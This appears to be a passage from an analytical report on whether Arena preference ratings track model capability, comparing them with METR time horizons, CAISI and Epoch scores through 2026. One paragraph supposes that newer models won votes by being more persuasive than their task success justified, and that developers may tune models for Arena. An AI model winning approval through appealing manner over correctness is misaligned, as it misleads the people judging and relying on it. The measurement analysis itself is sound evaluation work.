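Following the best models over time avoids some problems with comparing particular pairs, because a new leader usually improves on many kinds of task at once. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* lists Arena's top score as 1451 in October 2025, and CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of the leaderboard, lists it as 1502 ± 6 by spring 2026. On 20 September the best model on Arena's list of performance by price scored only 1506. Google's Gemini 4 models then raised the top score to 1527 by 22 November.

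Scores from different months are comparable only if the scale's zero point stays the same. Arena's changelog from July 2025 to October 2026 lists no change to the anchor that sets this point, but it does list several other changes that could shift scores. Arena gave more weight to rarely compared pairs in July 2025, filtered votes more consistently from January 2026, and added converted one-model chats in May 2026.

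The ratings of unchanged models show that these changes had little effect. Opus 4.6 was rated 1502 in spring, 1505 in September and 1503 in November. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 1451 in October 2025, and its November 2026 rating of 1445 without ties corresponds to about 1447 on the main scale. The 76-point rise in the top score is therefore a real lead over older models, not a drift in the scale, though part of it may be luck, since the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

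METR's time horizon instead measures progress by the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. Doubling the horizon raises the log-odds of success on every task by as much as halving the task's length would. If log-odds fall by one for each unit of natural log duration, a doubling adds 0.69 to the log-odds, or 120 Elo points. With the fitted slopes of 0.71 to 1.13 mentioned earlier, it adds 85 to 136 points.

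METR estimated in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in its most recent data. The next table applies those rates to eight months and compares the results with those from Arena and CAISI over similar periods.

| Measure | Period | Progress in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's top score | October 2025 to spring 2026 | 51, or about 70 without ties |
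| Time horizon, doubling every seven months | Eight months | 140 |
| Time horizon, doubling every four months | Eight months | 240 |
| CAISI, from the level of GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | August 2025 to April 2026 | 460 |

CAISI did not publish a score for GPT-5 in May, so the last row uses DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI judged to perform similarly. The two models are also level on Epoch's index. Scores on that index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 to 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.5, over the same months.

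All the task-based measures show faster progress than Arena does, by a factor of about two to seven. The time-horizon rows are extrapolated from older data and cover software and research tasks, which AI developers have concentrated on. Progress in ordinary conversation may actually have been slower. The task-based measures in the table also differ so much that none can be treated as the true gap when correcting a preference rating.

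From spring to late September 2026, Arena's top score rose by only four points, then by 21 in two months. Voters evidently recognised something in Gemini 4, although the earlier period alone might have suggested that they could no longer recognise improvements. The scores don't show whether they were responding to correctness or an appealing manner.

### Arena ratings as predictors of test results

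The best evidence that Arena ratings track capability comes from forecasting. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues used a model's release date to predict its Arena rating, then used that rating to predict its scores on agent benchmarks. They forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-Bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. CAISI measured 79% for Opus 4.6, released that February, but says its set-up tends to produce lower scores than those of other evaluators.

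A forecast this close shows that Arena ratings carried information about agents' abilities. It doesn't show that the rating gaps were the right size, because the slope of the curve relating ratings to benchmark scores is fitted to the data. If every 200 points of task success produced only 50 points on Arena, the curve would be four times as steep and the forecasts just as good. The forecasts also use models from several years, over which almost every ability improved together, so differences in style between two models from the same month hardly affect the trend.

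The relation between the two gaps may already have changed. Models released in mid-2025 had higher Arena ratings than the paper's trend implied, and one author tentatively suggested that they had become more persuasive. Greater persuasiveness would win new models votes that their success at tasks did not justify, widening the rating gap between them and older models. The new models may instead have improved in ways that matter in conversation but not on agent benchmarks, or developers may have got better at tuning models for Arena.

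Preference gaps can be stretched and compressed at the same time. Suppose a new model is 200 points better at tasks, voters detect a quarter of that, and its more persuasive manner adds 30 points. Its Arena lead would be 80 points, which is above the 50 expected from the trend but less than half of the difference in task success. The departure from trend in 2025 is therefore consistent with the small gaps of 2026, although it makes a single correction factor less credible.

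### Do rating points shrink among the strongest models?

If strong models are harder to judge, a given improvement in test results should correspond to fewer Arena points at the top of the scale than lower down. This can't be tested with CAISI's four models. At the bottom, the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini is smaller than its margin of error, so the number of Arena points per CAISI point is almost unknown. At the top, Arena and CAISI rank Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in opposite orders, which makes the ratio negative.

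Epoch's index covers older models. Comparing models from the same developer removes much of the difference in style between companies' models. The table divides each Arena gap, calculated without ties, by the corresponding gap in Epoch's index.

| Models | Gap in Epoch's index | Gap on Arena | Arena points per Epoch point |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini to GPT-5 | 8.6 | 98 to 121 | 11 to 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 5.9 | 37 | 6 |
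| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 11.3 | 56 to 64 | 5 to 6 |

The ratio is about half as large among the stronger models as it is for the step from o3-mini to GPT-5. This pattern appears for two developers, and we would expect it if voters detect a smaller share of improvements near the top.

The measurements are too rough to establish it. Epoch's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 152.3 to 163.1 and overlaps the interval for Opus 4.5, so the gap of 5.9 could be much smaller or larger. The first row gives a range because Arena rates o3-mini at two levels of reasoning. The last row uses Epoch's score for GPT-5.5 Pro because the score for GPT-5.5, the cheaper version, would narrow the gap and raise the ratio. But for the ratio to reach 11, GPT-5.5 would have to score about six points below the Pro version, which is more than the difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

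Even a reliable fall in the ratio could have more than one explanation. GPT-5 may already answer most Arena prompts correctly, leaving later models little room to improve on them. An expert who checked every answer would then find the same small gaps. Or voters may be failing to notice real improvements, in which case careful checking would widen the gaps. The November ratings can't distinguish these two cases because they don't show how often exactly one of the answers was right.

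A direct test would use the same prompts for both measurements. Researchers could give perhaps ten models, from o3-mini to the current leaders, several thousand checkable tasks like those Arena's visitors bring, and have people vote on the answers without seeing the results of the checks. They could then plot the rating gap between neighbouring models against the gap in task-success log-odds. A straight line through the origin would mean that the two scales differ only in their unit. If the line flattened among the best models, it would show that voters detect less of the difference between them. Scatter around the line would show how much each model's manner of answering raises or lowers its rating.
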